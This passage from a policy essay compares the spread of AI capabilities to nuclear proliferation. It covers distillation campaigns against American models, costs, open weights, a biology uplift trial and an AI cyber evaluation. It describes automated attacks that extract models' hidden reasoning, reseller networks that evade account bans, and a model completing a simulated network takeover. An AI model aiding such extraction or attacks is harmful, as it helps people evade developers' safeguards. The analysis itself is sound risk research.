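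| Alibaba | Not named | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, for its Qwen models |
| StepFun | Not named | Extraction of reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Not named | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

DeepSeek, the most famous of these companies, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic counted.

In September, OpenAI blamed people linked to Moonshot AI for a central part of a July campaign to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, which OpenAI described as "not necessarily successful". In its November note, OpenAI said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el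 razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

### Denials and double standards

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, but Moonshot AI had denied in July that Kimi K3 was the product of distillation.

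Western critics also accuse American developers of double standards, since they trained their own models on other people's books, articles and pictures and are fighting lawsuits over it. *distilling the arguments down*, from the newsletter aicopyright, recalls how fiercely the press made this point after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. The newsletter's favourite headline, from 404 Media, was "OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us". Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which calls for sanctions on the Chinese companies, accepts that any serious argument has to answer this objection.

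The objection weakens the companies' claim to be the injured party, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place or whether a student model without safeguards is dangerous.

### How much of a rival's ability came from distillation

Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own service and has reasonably good evidence of who was behind them. It matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff and to individual DeepSeek researchers, and compared MiniMax's activity with the company's published product plans. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account of this, but OpenAI and the American agencies have made similar accusations. The agencies said the campaigns were likely to have had "Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government ordered them.

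Nobody outside the Chinese companies has measured how much the answers improved their models. Toner considered the evidence of distillation strong and thought distillation must have helped at least somewhat. But she told the committee that public information did not show how important it was, and that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers kept up. She gave at least equal weight to other factors, including innovation by Chinese scientists and other ways of acquiring American secrets. Just Security also concedes that the gain is hard to measure from outside.

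The agencies' word "core" is therefore stronger than the published evidence supports, since that evidence consists mostly of query counts. Anthropic's claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models is more cautious but also unmeasured. 80,000 Hours inferred that distillation has a large effect because China's models trail America's by less than its chip supply would suggest. Distillation may explain some of that difference, but so may rented foreign data centres, published research and good engineers.

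Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that they do a lot of their own work. That spending would be odd if they could get most of what they needed from Claude's answers.

Lambert thinks distillation is useful mainly when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, because the first set of good examples is hard to get. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning contributes more of a model's final performance. He also says that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of open models have had trouble replacing older teachers with newer ones. He builds open models himself, so he has an interest in playing down the charge but also direct experience of the technique.

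According to CyberScoop, the agencies listed Anthropic's Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot AI had distilled for its Kimi models. But Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, given when the two models appeared. Both could be right if Moonshot AI collected answers from Fable 5 too late to make much use of them in K3.

The agencies also objected that the roughly $6 million DeepSeek claimed for a training run leaves out the cost of distilled data. The data itself may have cost little to buy. Most providers charge $15 per million tokens for text written by K3, so ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, and even several times that would add little to DeepSeek's total. The large expense missing from the $6 million is the cost of building a teacher model capable of producing that data, which American companies had already paid.

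### OpenAI's student models

To measure the effect of distillation properly, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and compare the results. OpenAI has published a similar experiment on hidden reasoning. Its researchers trained two versions of one pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other learned from what a customer normally sees, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of software tools.

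After supervised fine-tuning, the version trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than the version trained on summaries. The researchers then trained both versions further with reinforcement learning, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes. Afterward, the exact-reasoning version did better only at the highest compute per task tested, according to OKDIARIO. With less compute, the summary version did better, possibly because a student that has copied long chains of reasoning needs more compute to write them out.

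OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning may limit the spread of skills useful in cyberattacks. That is a reasonable conclusion from the first stage, but the benefit looks modest after the second. Lambert believes that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on, yet the student that never saw the reasoning remained competitive. But the advantage of training on the exact reasoning shrank after reinforcement learning, which fits his view that later training reduces the influence of distilled data. Both students learned from the teacher, so comparing their scores doesn't measure how much distillation helped overall. OpenAI also ran the experiment itself and has a commercial reason to keep its models' reasoning private.

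### Defences, and their cost to customers

OpenAI trains its models not to reveal their hidden reasoning, and uses other software to check requests and replies for signs of extraction. In the company's tests, automated attacks that tried to extract the reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. These defences protect only the reasoning, because customers still need the answers, and another model can be trained on them too.

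To prevent this copying, companies look for groups of accounts that behave alike, close them, and share what they learn with other providers. The resellers quickly replace closed accounts. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing extraction queries with unrelated requests. Toner warned the senators that stricter checks would also catch legitimate customers.

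MeriTalk reports that the September advisory also recommended that companies subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, so that the replies are less useful as training data. In the laboratory, researchers have had some success altering a teacher model's reasoning so that a student model learns less from it, without making the teacher less accurate. It is difficult to choose which customers to target. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers with no way of finding out, which would be serious for a hospital or a bank.

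### India's reactor

The closest nuclear precedent is civil assistance that a country turned to military use. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not provide for the inspections that later became standard. The reactor, known as CIRUS, started up in 1960. India built its own plant to separate plutonium from the spent fuel, and in May 1974 it used some of that plutonium in a nuclear test in the Rajasthan desert.

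India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied that it had broken its word. Canada had told India beforehand that it would not accept this interpretation, and it ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The test also led the main nuclear exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear sales.

India and a distiller both used something that its owner had supplied for another purpose. In each case the same activity can be innocent. A research reactor produces plutonium whatever its operator intends, and a request to analyse data looks the same whether it comes from an accountant or from a developer training a student model. India and the distiller also had to do substantial work before they could use what they had received. Both suppliers relied on a promise, which for an AI company is the contract that customers accept when they open an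 account.

Permission is one weak point in the comparison. Canada chose India as a customer, whereas Anthropic had barred Chinese companies from using Claude and says they gained access through fraudulent accounts. That is more like a smuggler using a front company to hide the real buyer. A company that opens an account in its own name, then uses the answers to train a competitor, is closer to India's case.

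The CIRUS reactor also gave India more of what it lacked than distillation gives a developer. The reactor produced plutonium, but distillation supplies only data, so a developer short of chips is still short of them afterwards.

The biggest difference is the number of customers. Canada knew where its reactor was and which government ran it, and could stop helping when India broke their understanding. An AI company serves millions of people, many of them through other companies' services, and its products would be much less useful if it had to investigate every buyer as Canada could have investigated India. The pace also differs. India's test came 14 years after the reactor started up, while MiniMax began learning from a new Claude model within a day of its release.

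The nuclear remedy of fewer sales, stricter conditions and inspectors would therefore be hard to apply to a product that companies sell by the million. It would suit a model offered only to a short list of known organisations, but the developer would lose most of its customers.

### Who could use this route

Extraction is mostly useful to companies that already build models. They have the staff and the chips, and they want broad abilities, such as coding, that any paying customer can get the teacher model to demonstrate. Extraction can save them a good deal of work, though nobody knows how much.

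Copying a model this way would be less attractive to a small group that wanted one harmful ability. The group could avoid the cost of the main training stage by starting with an open-weight model, but it would still have to collect and filter a large number of answers. The teacher model might refuse to answer questions in that field, and its owner would be watching for misuse. The group may do better to let a company do the extracting. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of their models, so anyone who downloads them gets whatever those models learned from Claude or GPT.

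## How a fixed capability gets cheaper and is given away

DeepSeek could give away a strong model partly because such models had become much cheaper to train. By the company's account, its training run cost about a seventh of what GPT-4's had cost roughly two years earlier. Over the same period, the most expensive training runs became more expensive.

### Frontier and fixed-capability targets

Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, but the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A policy can therefore have a frontier target, which is the most advanced models of the day, whatever they can do. Or it can have a fixed-capability target, which is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid or engineer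 smallpox in a garage.

Misuse depends mostly on fixed capabilities because, as Nevo observed, a newer release does not make an older model any less dangerous. A country trying to lead the world in AI, by contrast, cares mainly about the frontier.

Toner thinks export controls on chips can realistically limit how many developers build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but are useless for stopping somebody from putting eight chips in a basement. Eight expensive data-centre chips are enough to run Kimi K3.

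She illustrates the problem with an imaginary history of the bomb, in which advances in nuclear technology keep reducing how much uranium a small weapon needs and how far that uranium must be enriched. At first, governments only need to track large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. As the amounts shrink, they have to watch more and more people, until anyone with a big enough plot of land is a suspect because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls become more invasive and less effective every year.

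Toner says that nuclear weapons technology has fortunately not progressed in this way, but AI has. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

### Wider access and a longer lead

Falling costs don't bring poor developers level with rich ones, because the rich ones benefit too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set this out in a simple model. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) computing operations, where f_h depends on how much computing a dollar buys. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the algorithms. Putting the two together gives

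**p = f_a(f_h(i))**

Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. As they improve, a given level of performance takes a smaller investment, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given investment also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

In their example, a large company, a smaller firm and an individual each have a fixed budget, and at first none of them can afford to train a model with an ability called Capability X. The large company can afford it after one round of efficiency gains, the smaller firm after a second, and the individual after a third. By then the large company has moved on to abilities that the other two cannot afford.

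Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment in computing rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mainly at the largest developers. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a frontier run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. If that growth continues and the cost of a fixed capability falls threefold a year, then in two years a frontier run will cost nearly six times as much as it does today, while matching today's model will cost a ninth as much as it does now.

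Leading developers also keep their best methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Smaller developers must then rediscover the methods or wait for someone who knows them to change jobs.

The lead matters less where a task has a ceiling. Software could recognise handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so further progress made hardly any difference and everyone else could catch up. Some harmful tasks may also have a ceiling, beyond which a better model gives an attacker no more help. A leader's better model is then useful mainly for defence. It might find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works in every field. Even a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone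 designed with a weaker model.

Their model also assumes that capabilities are expensive at first, but a few may not be. Training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, which OpenAI developed in the same year. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they note that specialised biological models could be an exception.

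### From $100 million to $1 million

Suppose that a capability costs $100 million to train today and that the necessary spending falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it costs $100 million divided by r^t. An actor with a budget of B million dollars can afford it after

**t = ln(100 / B) / ln(r)**

years. With a budget of $1 million and a threefold annual fall, that is 4.605 divided by 1.099, or about 4.2 years. The table gives the wait for three budgets and three rates.

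| Budget | Cost falls threefold a year | Sixfold | Sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| $100,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years |

The threefold rate has the most evidence. Pilz and colleagues report that training software to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. The company Mosaic claimed to have matched GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the price, a factor of 3.2 a year. Separate estimates for algorithms and chips give a similar rate. The computing power needed to classify images halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and the amount of computing that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, which gives a combined factor of 3.6 a year.

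Most of this evidence is about image recognition, and Mosaic's figure is a company's claim about its own product. For language models, researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (plausible range five to fourteen). With the same improvement in chips added, the cost falls about fourfold a year, with a range of two and a half to seven and a half times. The sixfold rate is therefore plausible but towards the top of the range. The sixteenfold rate is well outside it and is best read as a hypothetical case in which progress becomes much faster.

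The uncertainty matters to anyone preparing a defence, because an actor with $1 million waits two and a half years longer at the slowest of the three rates than at the fastest.

The waits in the table are probably too short for a small group. The rates cover only computing, not research staff, the other large expense, and they assume that the group knows the latest methods. However, the rates describe performance on a test, and useful real-world abilities can appear quite suddenly as test performance improves, so nobody can use the rates to predict the year when a model will first be able to help with a particular attack.

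A group that plans to wait can also get the capability much sooner from someone else's model than by training its own. A developer with $10 million can train such a model in half the time at any of the three rates, and if it then publishes the weights, the group can download them the same day. The group's own budget then hardly matters, because its wait depends on the richest developer that is able to train such a model and willing to give it away.

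### How far open models trail

That wait has recently been several months. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months and warned against generalising from its result.

This kind of lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of ability and an open model first matching it. Epoch AI measures the lag in general ability by combining the results of many benchmarks, so an open model can catch up overall while still being well behind at a particular task. The Institute's figure is more useful to a defender because it measures the lag in hacking, which is one of the main harms at issue. But it covers only that field, and an open model that is five months behind at hacking could be one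 month or two years behind at virology. The two estimates also both include four months, so they are only weak evidence that open models lag further in cyber tasks than elsewhere.

80,000 Hours reported a gap of six and a half months between China and the United States. That figure compares countries, whether or not their developers publish model weights, so it is not the same as either of these.

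The measured lag between closed and open models can be too short or too long. It is usually counted from the closed model's release, but the company may have been using the model privately before then. If it had the model for three months before the release, a measured lag of four months is really seven. Open models may also look better on benchmarks than they are in use, because developers know which tests people will judge them by. That would also make the measured lag too short. But people can improve an open model after its release, which may eventually make it better at a given task than its first scores suggested, and the measured lag would then be too long.

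Even allowing for large errors in these estimates, a group would do better to wait for an open model than to build its own. In the example above, a group with $1 million had to wait 4.2 years at the threefold rate before it could afford to train its own model. If an open developer is seven months behind, the group saves more than three and a half years and nearly all of its money. Higher training costs would affect such a group only if they also delayed the open developer.

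The lag may not stay at four months, because it depends on a few companies deciding to publish, and any of them could stop.

### Publishing the weights

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 has no close nuclear counterpart. Governments have published a lot of nuclear research, but its readers still had to build factories, and the Soviet Union never delivered the finished bomb it had promised China.

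Incentives explain part of the difference. A government that gave away a warhead would be arming a possible enemy, while Moonshot AI can hope that publishing K3 will bring it reputation, customers and a community of programmers who build on its model.

Openness also benefits people outside the company. Researchers can examine an open model thoroughly. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to a supplier, and customers can change provider if one raises its prices. Pilz and colleagues expect people to find many more uses for capabilities once they reach individuals and small research groups, who have a wider range of interests than companies do.

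Some of these benefits don't require publishing the model. Elizabeth Seger and others have proposed structured access, in which approved researchers can study a model without getting a copy they can pass on. This would help somebody checking a model for dangerous abilities, but not the hospital or the small company. The developer would also decide which researchers to approve.

The main objection to publishing weights is that nobody can take them back, which Pilz and colleagues call "irreversible proliferation". A developer that discovers a problem in a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it. If the model is open, the developer can only publish a better version and hope that people use it, and those who mean harm will keep the old one.

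This matters more because developers often don't know exactly what they are releasing. Some abilities become apparent only after many people have used a model. Toner also worries that somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A release that was reasonable at the time could then turn out badly a year later.

Defenders of openness reasonably reply that one more release adds little danger if an equally capable model is already available. This argument doesn't apply to the first open model to reach a dangerous level, whose release does nearly all the irreversible damage. The case for caution is therefore much stronger for a model like K3, which was among the most capable of its time, than for a small one that can only do what others already can.

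As training gets cheaper, more developers can reach any given level of capability, and only one of them needs to publish its weights for that capability to become freely available. Kahn and Horowitz compared nuclear non-proliferation to a cartel. A cartel of AI developers would have to admit new members every year and persuade each one to keep its weights private, even those with the most to gain from publishing.

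Some opponents of AI non-proliferation conclude that trying to stop the spread would be draconian and futile. Toner agrees with much of this but points out that the danger remains. She values the current practice of keeping the newest models closed for some months because it gives defenders time to prepare.

### Did enriching uranium get cheaper?

Toner's remark that nuclear technology never developed like AI is right about her example, since nobody has found a way to make a bomb from the uranium in a garden. But most of the cost of a bomb is in the plant that makes the fissile material, and the history of those plants is less reassuring.

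The Manhattan Project largely abandoned the gas centrifuge in favour of other methods, but the centrifuge later became the main worry in nuclear proliferation. In *Zippe's Centrifuges*, Wellerstein (2012) recommends an article by his friend R. Scott Kemp as the best account he has read of how this happened. Kemp teaches nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and used to advise the US State Department.

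Enrichment plants became much smaller. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of Oak Ridge with a centrifuge plant of the 1960s. Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. A centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit into a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it. Kemp thought that such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

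Oak Ridge had cost about $19 billion in 2012 dollars. The cost of starting to enrich uranium for a bomb therefore fell nearly a thousandfold in about 70 years, an average of around 9 per cent a year. This comparison overstates the fall, because the Oak Ridge spending covered several enrichment methods at once and was meant to supply more than one bomb a year. Even so, the cost of training a model would fall just as far in a little over six years if it kept falling threefold a year.

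Most of the nuclear improvement came from one change of method, and the basic centrifuge has changed little since. Kemp, quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), says the technology needed for a bomb stayed the same while countries' own abilities "steadily grew over the last half-century". Engineering tools that were the best in the world in the 1950s became ordinary. In AI, by contrast, the methods also keep improving.

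Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he looked at 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He found that the technological barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

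Accounts of the study give slightly different numbers. Nextgov reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources, while Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 13 of 20 that built enrichment facilities without outside help. On either count, most of the countries in the study succeeded on their own. But the countries studied had all chosen to try, so they may have been better prepared than others. Kemp's claim about nearly all states goes somewhat beyond his cases, and the rest of it depends on the government studies.

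American officials had foreseen this. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* reports that Union Carbide, a contractor for the commission that ran the American nuclear programme, found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly develop a centrifuge plant, although it would need help to do so quickly. It also reports that in 1960 the commission's staff recommended making the technology secret. The staff accepted that secrecy could limit only the spread of the latest advances, so they also wanted safeguards on centrifuge exports and controls on the uranium trade.

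In Toner's terms, secrecy protected the frontier of centrifuge design but not the fixed capability of making one bomb. Kemp similarly thinks that export controls still help limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and hinder other routes to a bomb, but that a country that wants only a few weapons can make do with a design from the 1960s.

### Why so few countries followed

If the equipment is so easy to make, there should be many more nuclear powers. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013), published before Kemp's article, offers strong evidence against the view that the bomb has become easy to build. Hymans counts 17 projects whose governments clearly committed themselves to building a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten begun since, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years.

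Hymans does not think poverty explains this. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. The countries that failed started out richer on average than those that succeeded, with an income per person of $5,520 compared with $3,773. He also gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limited credit, because its inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, when the slowdown was already well under way.

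Hymans blames bad management for the slower pace of later projects. Early projects generally let scientists and engineers control their own work. Many later ones were run by governments whose powerful leaders could interfere in technical decisions and reward flattery over competence. China seems to be an exception, because Mao's government was as domineering as any, yet its project took only nine years. Hymans credits Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who protected his experts from politics and finished three years early. Hymans argues that under an ordinary manager, the project would have continued into the Cultural Revolution and probably stalled.

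With only 17 cases, a few different judgements about what counts as a serious project would change the averages. The countries that tried after 1970 are also an unusual group, because many of the best-organised states could have built a bomb and decided not to. Italy and Sweden, for example, both developed centrifuges but did not build bombs. Hymans has therefore shown that cheap technology is not enough, but Kemp can still be right that the technology became cheap. Kemp himself says that a state must still know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not.

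Montgomery uses Kemp's own data in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* to argue that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, "a nonproliferation success". Pakistan took six years to complete the design that Khan had stolen, while countries that developed simple machines themselves took an average of two years. Khan's customers received the same difficult design, and because they all used the same parts, intelligence agencies could follow the shipments.

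That is good evidence against buying from Khan, but it somewhat supports Kemp's view of building, because two years is not long. "Success" is also a strong word for a process that ended with Pakistan holding nuclear weapons and North Korea making its own centrifuges, although North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium.

Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, accepts Kemp's argument and asks why the treaty has nevertheless worked so well. Only nine states are known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear activities after joining it, and by his count seven of them gave up or were persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. He thinks most members prefer a world in which their neighbours don't have the bomb. Kemp concludes that governments should focus less on equipment and more on reducing a state's desire for a bomb, by easing the threats it faces and making the weapon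 a source of shame rather than status.

Hardly any of this restraint applies to an open-weight model. Governments can negotiate with fewer than 200 states, most of which have alliances and trade to lose, but they cannot bargain with a group they have never heard of. Poor management also doesn't prevent a group from obtaining the model. Iraq could not buy a well-run enrichment programme for a billion dollars, but even a badly run group can spend an afternoon downloading a model that a well-run company has already built.

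## From having a model to causing harm

A group that has downloaded a capable model has a general tool. To do serious harm with it, the group may also need practical skill, materials, a vulnerable target and months of undisturbed work. By contrast, the owner of a finished nuclear bomb has nothing left to make, though getting it to a target and setting it off may still be very hard.

How much of this work remains depends on the kind of harm.

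| Aim | What a model can supply | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Knowledge of software flaws, working code and much of the labour of an attack | A target, access to it and some way to use what is inside |
| Making a biological weapon | Advice, planning and analysis of data | A laboratory, materials, practical skill and time |
| Making a nuclear bomb | Background knowledge, much of it public for decades | Fissile material above all, then people who can build the weapon |

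### Having the bomb and having a better model

In their AI Frontiers commentary, Kahn and Horowitz call the value of a nuclear weapon binary, since a country either has one or doesn't. Even an old bomb gives a country standing that an old aircraft carrier or machine gun does not. They group AI with the carriers and guns because its usefulness depends on how well it performs. They also stress that AI is not itself a weapon, and point out that having more people with physics doctorates also makes it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates doctorates like weapons.

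Their example of the bomb's importance is the Israeli and American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no bomb, so the example also shows that other governments care a great deal about how close a country is to getting one. Nuclear capability therefore comes in degrees too, though the last step is much bigger than the others.

Kahn and Horowitz allow one possible exception for AI. A breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage. They consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

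Misuse doesn't require anything so dramatic, because an ability that rises gradually can still cross a dangerous level. A river rises by a few centimetres at a time, but a house on its bank is either dry or flooded. Suppose that a harmful task requires skill D, that an actor has skill S, and that a model adds M. In this very simplified picture, the actor succeeds once

**S + M ≥ D**

M may grow only a little with each release, but the actor goes from failing to succeeding at a particular point. A trained biologist, who has a higher S, reaches that point earlier than a beginner. The date on which AI becomes dangerous therefore differs for each task and each kind of actor. Real skills don't simply add up, because a beginner may be unable to use advice that would be very valuable to an expert.

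All this is consistent with Kahn and Horowitz's claim, which is about how valuable AI is to a state. A slightly better model is usually slightly more valuable to a state, but a model may be useless to someone with one harmful project until it is good enough for that project.

AI companies already set levels of this kind. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

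A country knows it has a working bomb when a test explodes. A company has no comparably clear sign that its model has crossed a dangerous level, so it has to judge from test scores and may have to act before it is sure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections meant to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It described this as a precaution, taken because the model had performed better in the company's tests.

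### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

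The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Participants received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no instruction in the laboratory work. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

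The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks. The results were far below what anyone had predicted.

| Completed all three central tasks | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

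The difference between four people and five could easily be due to chance, but the trial could also easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore ran a further analysis after seeing the results, combining all five tasks and allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that someone with a language model would succeed 1.42 times as often at a typical task of this kind as someone without one. If the assumptions of the analysis are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74, a moderate hindrance, and 2.62, more than a doubling (the 95 per cent credible interval), and an 85.5 per cent probability that models helped at all.

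This analysis was devised after the fact, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance, although Hong and colleagues got similar overall estimates from other versions of it. Other results also suggest some benefit. People with models were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and those who had the models thought them less useful by the end.

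The benefit looks much larger for tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems of this kind, and those with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. The models alone often did even better, so the beginners were evidently not using them as well as they could have.

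### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the difference is that laboratory work, like bomb-making, depends on tacit knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge. It was a pilot study with Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory.

A reanalysis of the Boston trial suggests that this is only part of the answer. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports on work by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Their researchers read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one task whose first step, choosing components, people could do entirely at a computer.

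By the new count, only 29 of the 77 participants with models made a last attempt that could have worked. Of these, 12 finished the task, a success rate of as much as 41 per cent. The original analysis implied a rate of 21 per cent because it counted all 56 participants who had asked for the right components, which made it seem that most of them had failed at the lab work. But many had asked for several components and, according to their notebooks, then used the wrong ones.

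The 41 per cent figure is probably too high for the whole group, because people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Still, the reanalysis is good evidence that wrong advice from the models held many participants back. This matters for predicting future risk because better models can correct bad advice much faster than people can acquire practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly written questions better.

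*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, another SecureBio article, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that basic techniques take days or weeks to learn, while expert judgement takes years, and that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basics. The trial gives some support to the claim about techniques, since more than half of the participants without models grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be much harder. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, which is somewhat reassuring about beginners working alone for eight weeks.

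Even someone who completed every task would have been a long way from a weapon. The trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. A group planning an attack would have to arrange all of this without attracting attention. But it could also take longer than eight weeks, recruit people with training and use newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

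AI companies have become less confident since then. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a skilled person do dangerous biological research. The report mentions Claude Opus 4, which participants in the trial could use. Anthropic says the evidence is no longer certain for its current models and it cannot give the same assurance, so it has restricted a wide range of biological requests.

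This doesn't contradict the trial, which used older models and tested beginners. Anthropic could not rule out that its new models would help somebody make a weapon, but it has not shown that they would. The company has some reason not to exaggerate the danger, because the restrictions inconvenience paying scientists, but it also benefits from a reputation for caution. A trial with 2026 models and some experienced participants would be much more informative than either piece of evidence.

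Even a large improvement in laboratory skill might raise the overall danger by less than it appears to. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit. They apparently saw laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles. Forecasters had greatly overestimated success in the Boston trial, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a doubled risk would still be very serious.

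### Attacks that stay inside a computer

Much less work remains when the target is a computer network. The attacker doesn't need a laboratory, and a model connected to the right software can carry out many of the steps itself.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, by having it attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that it would take people about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

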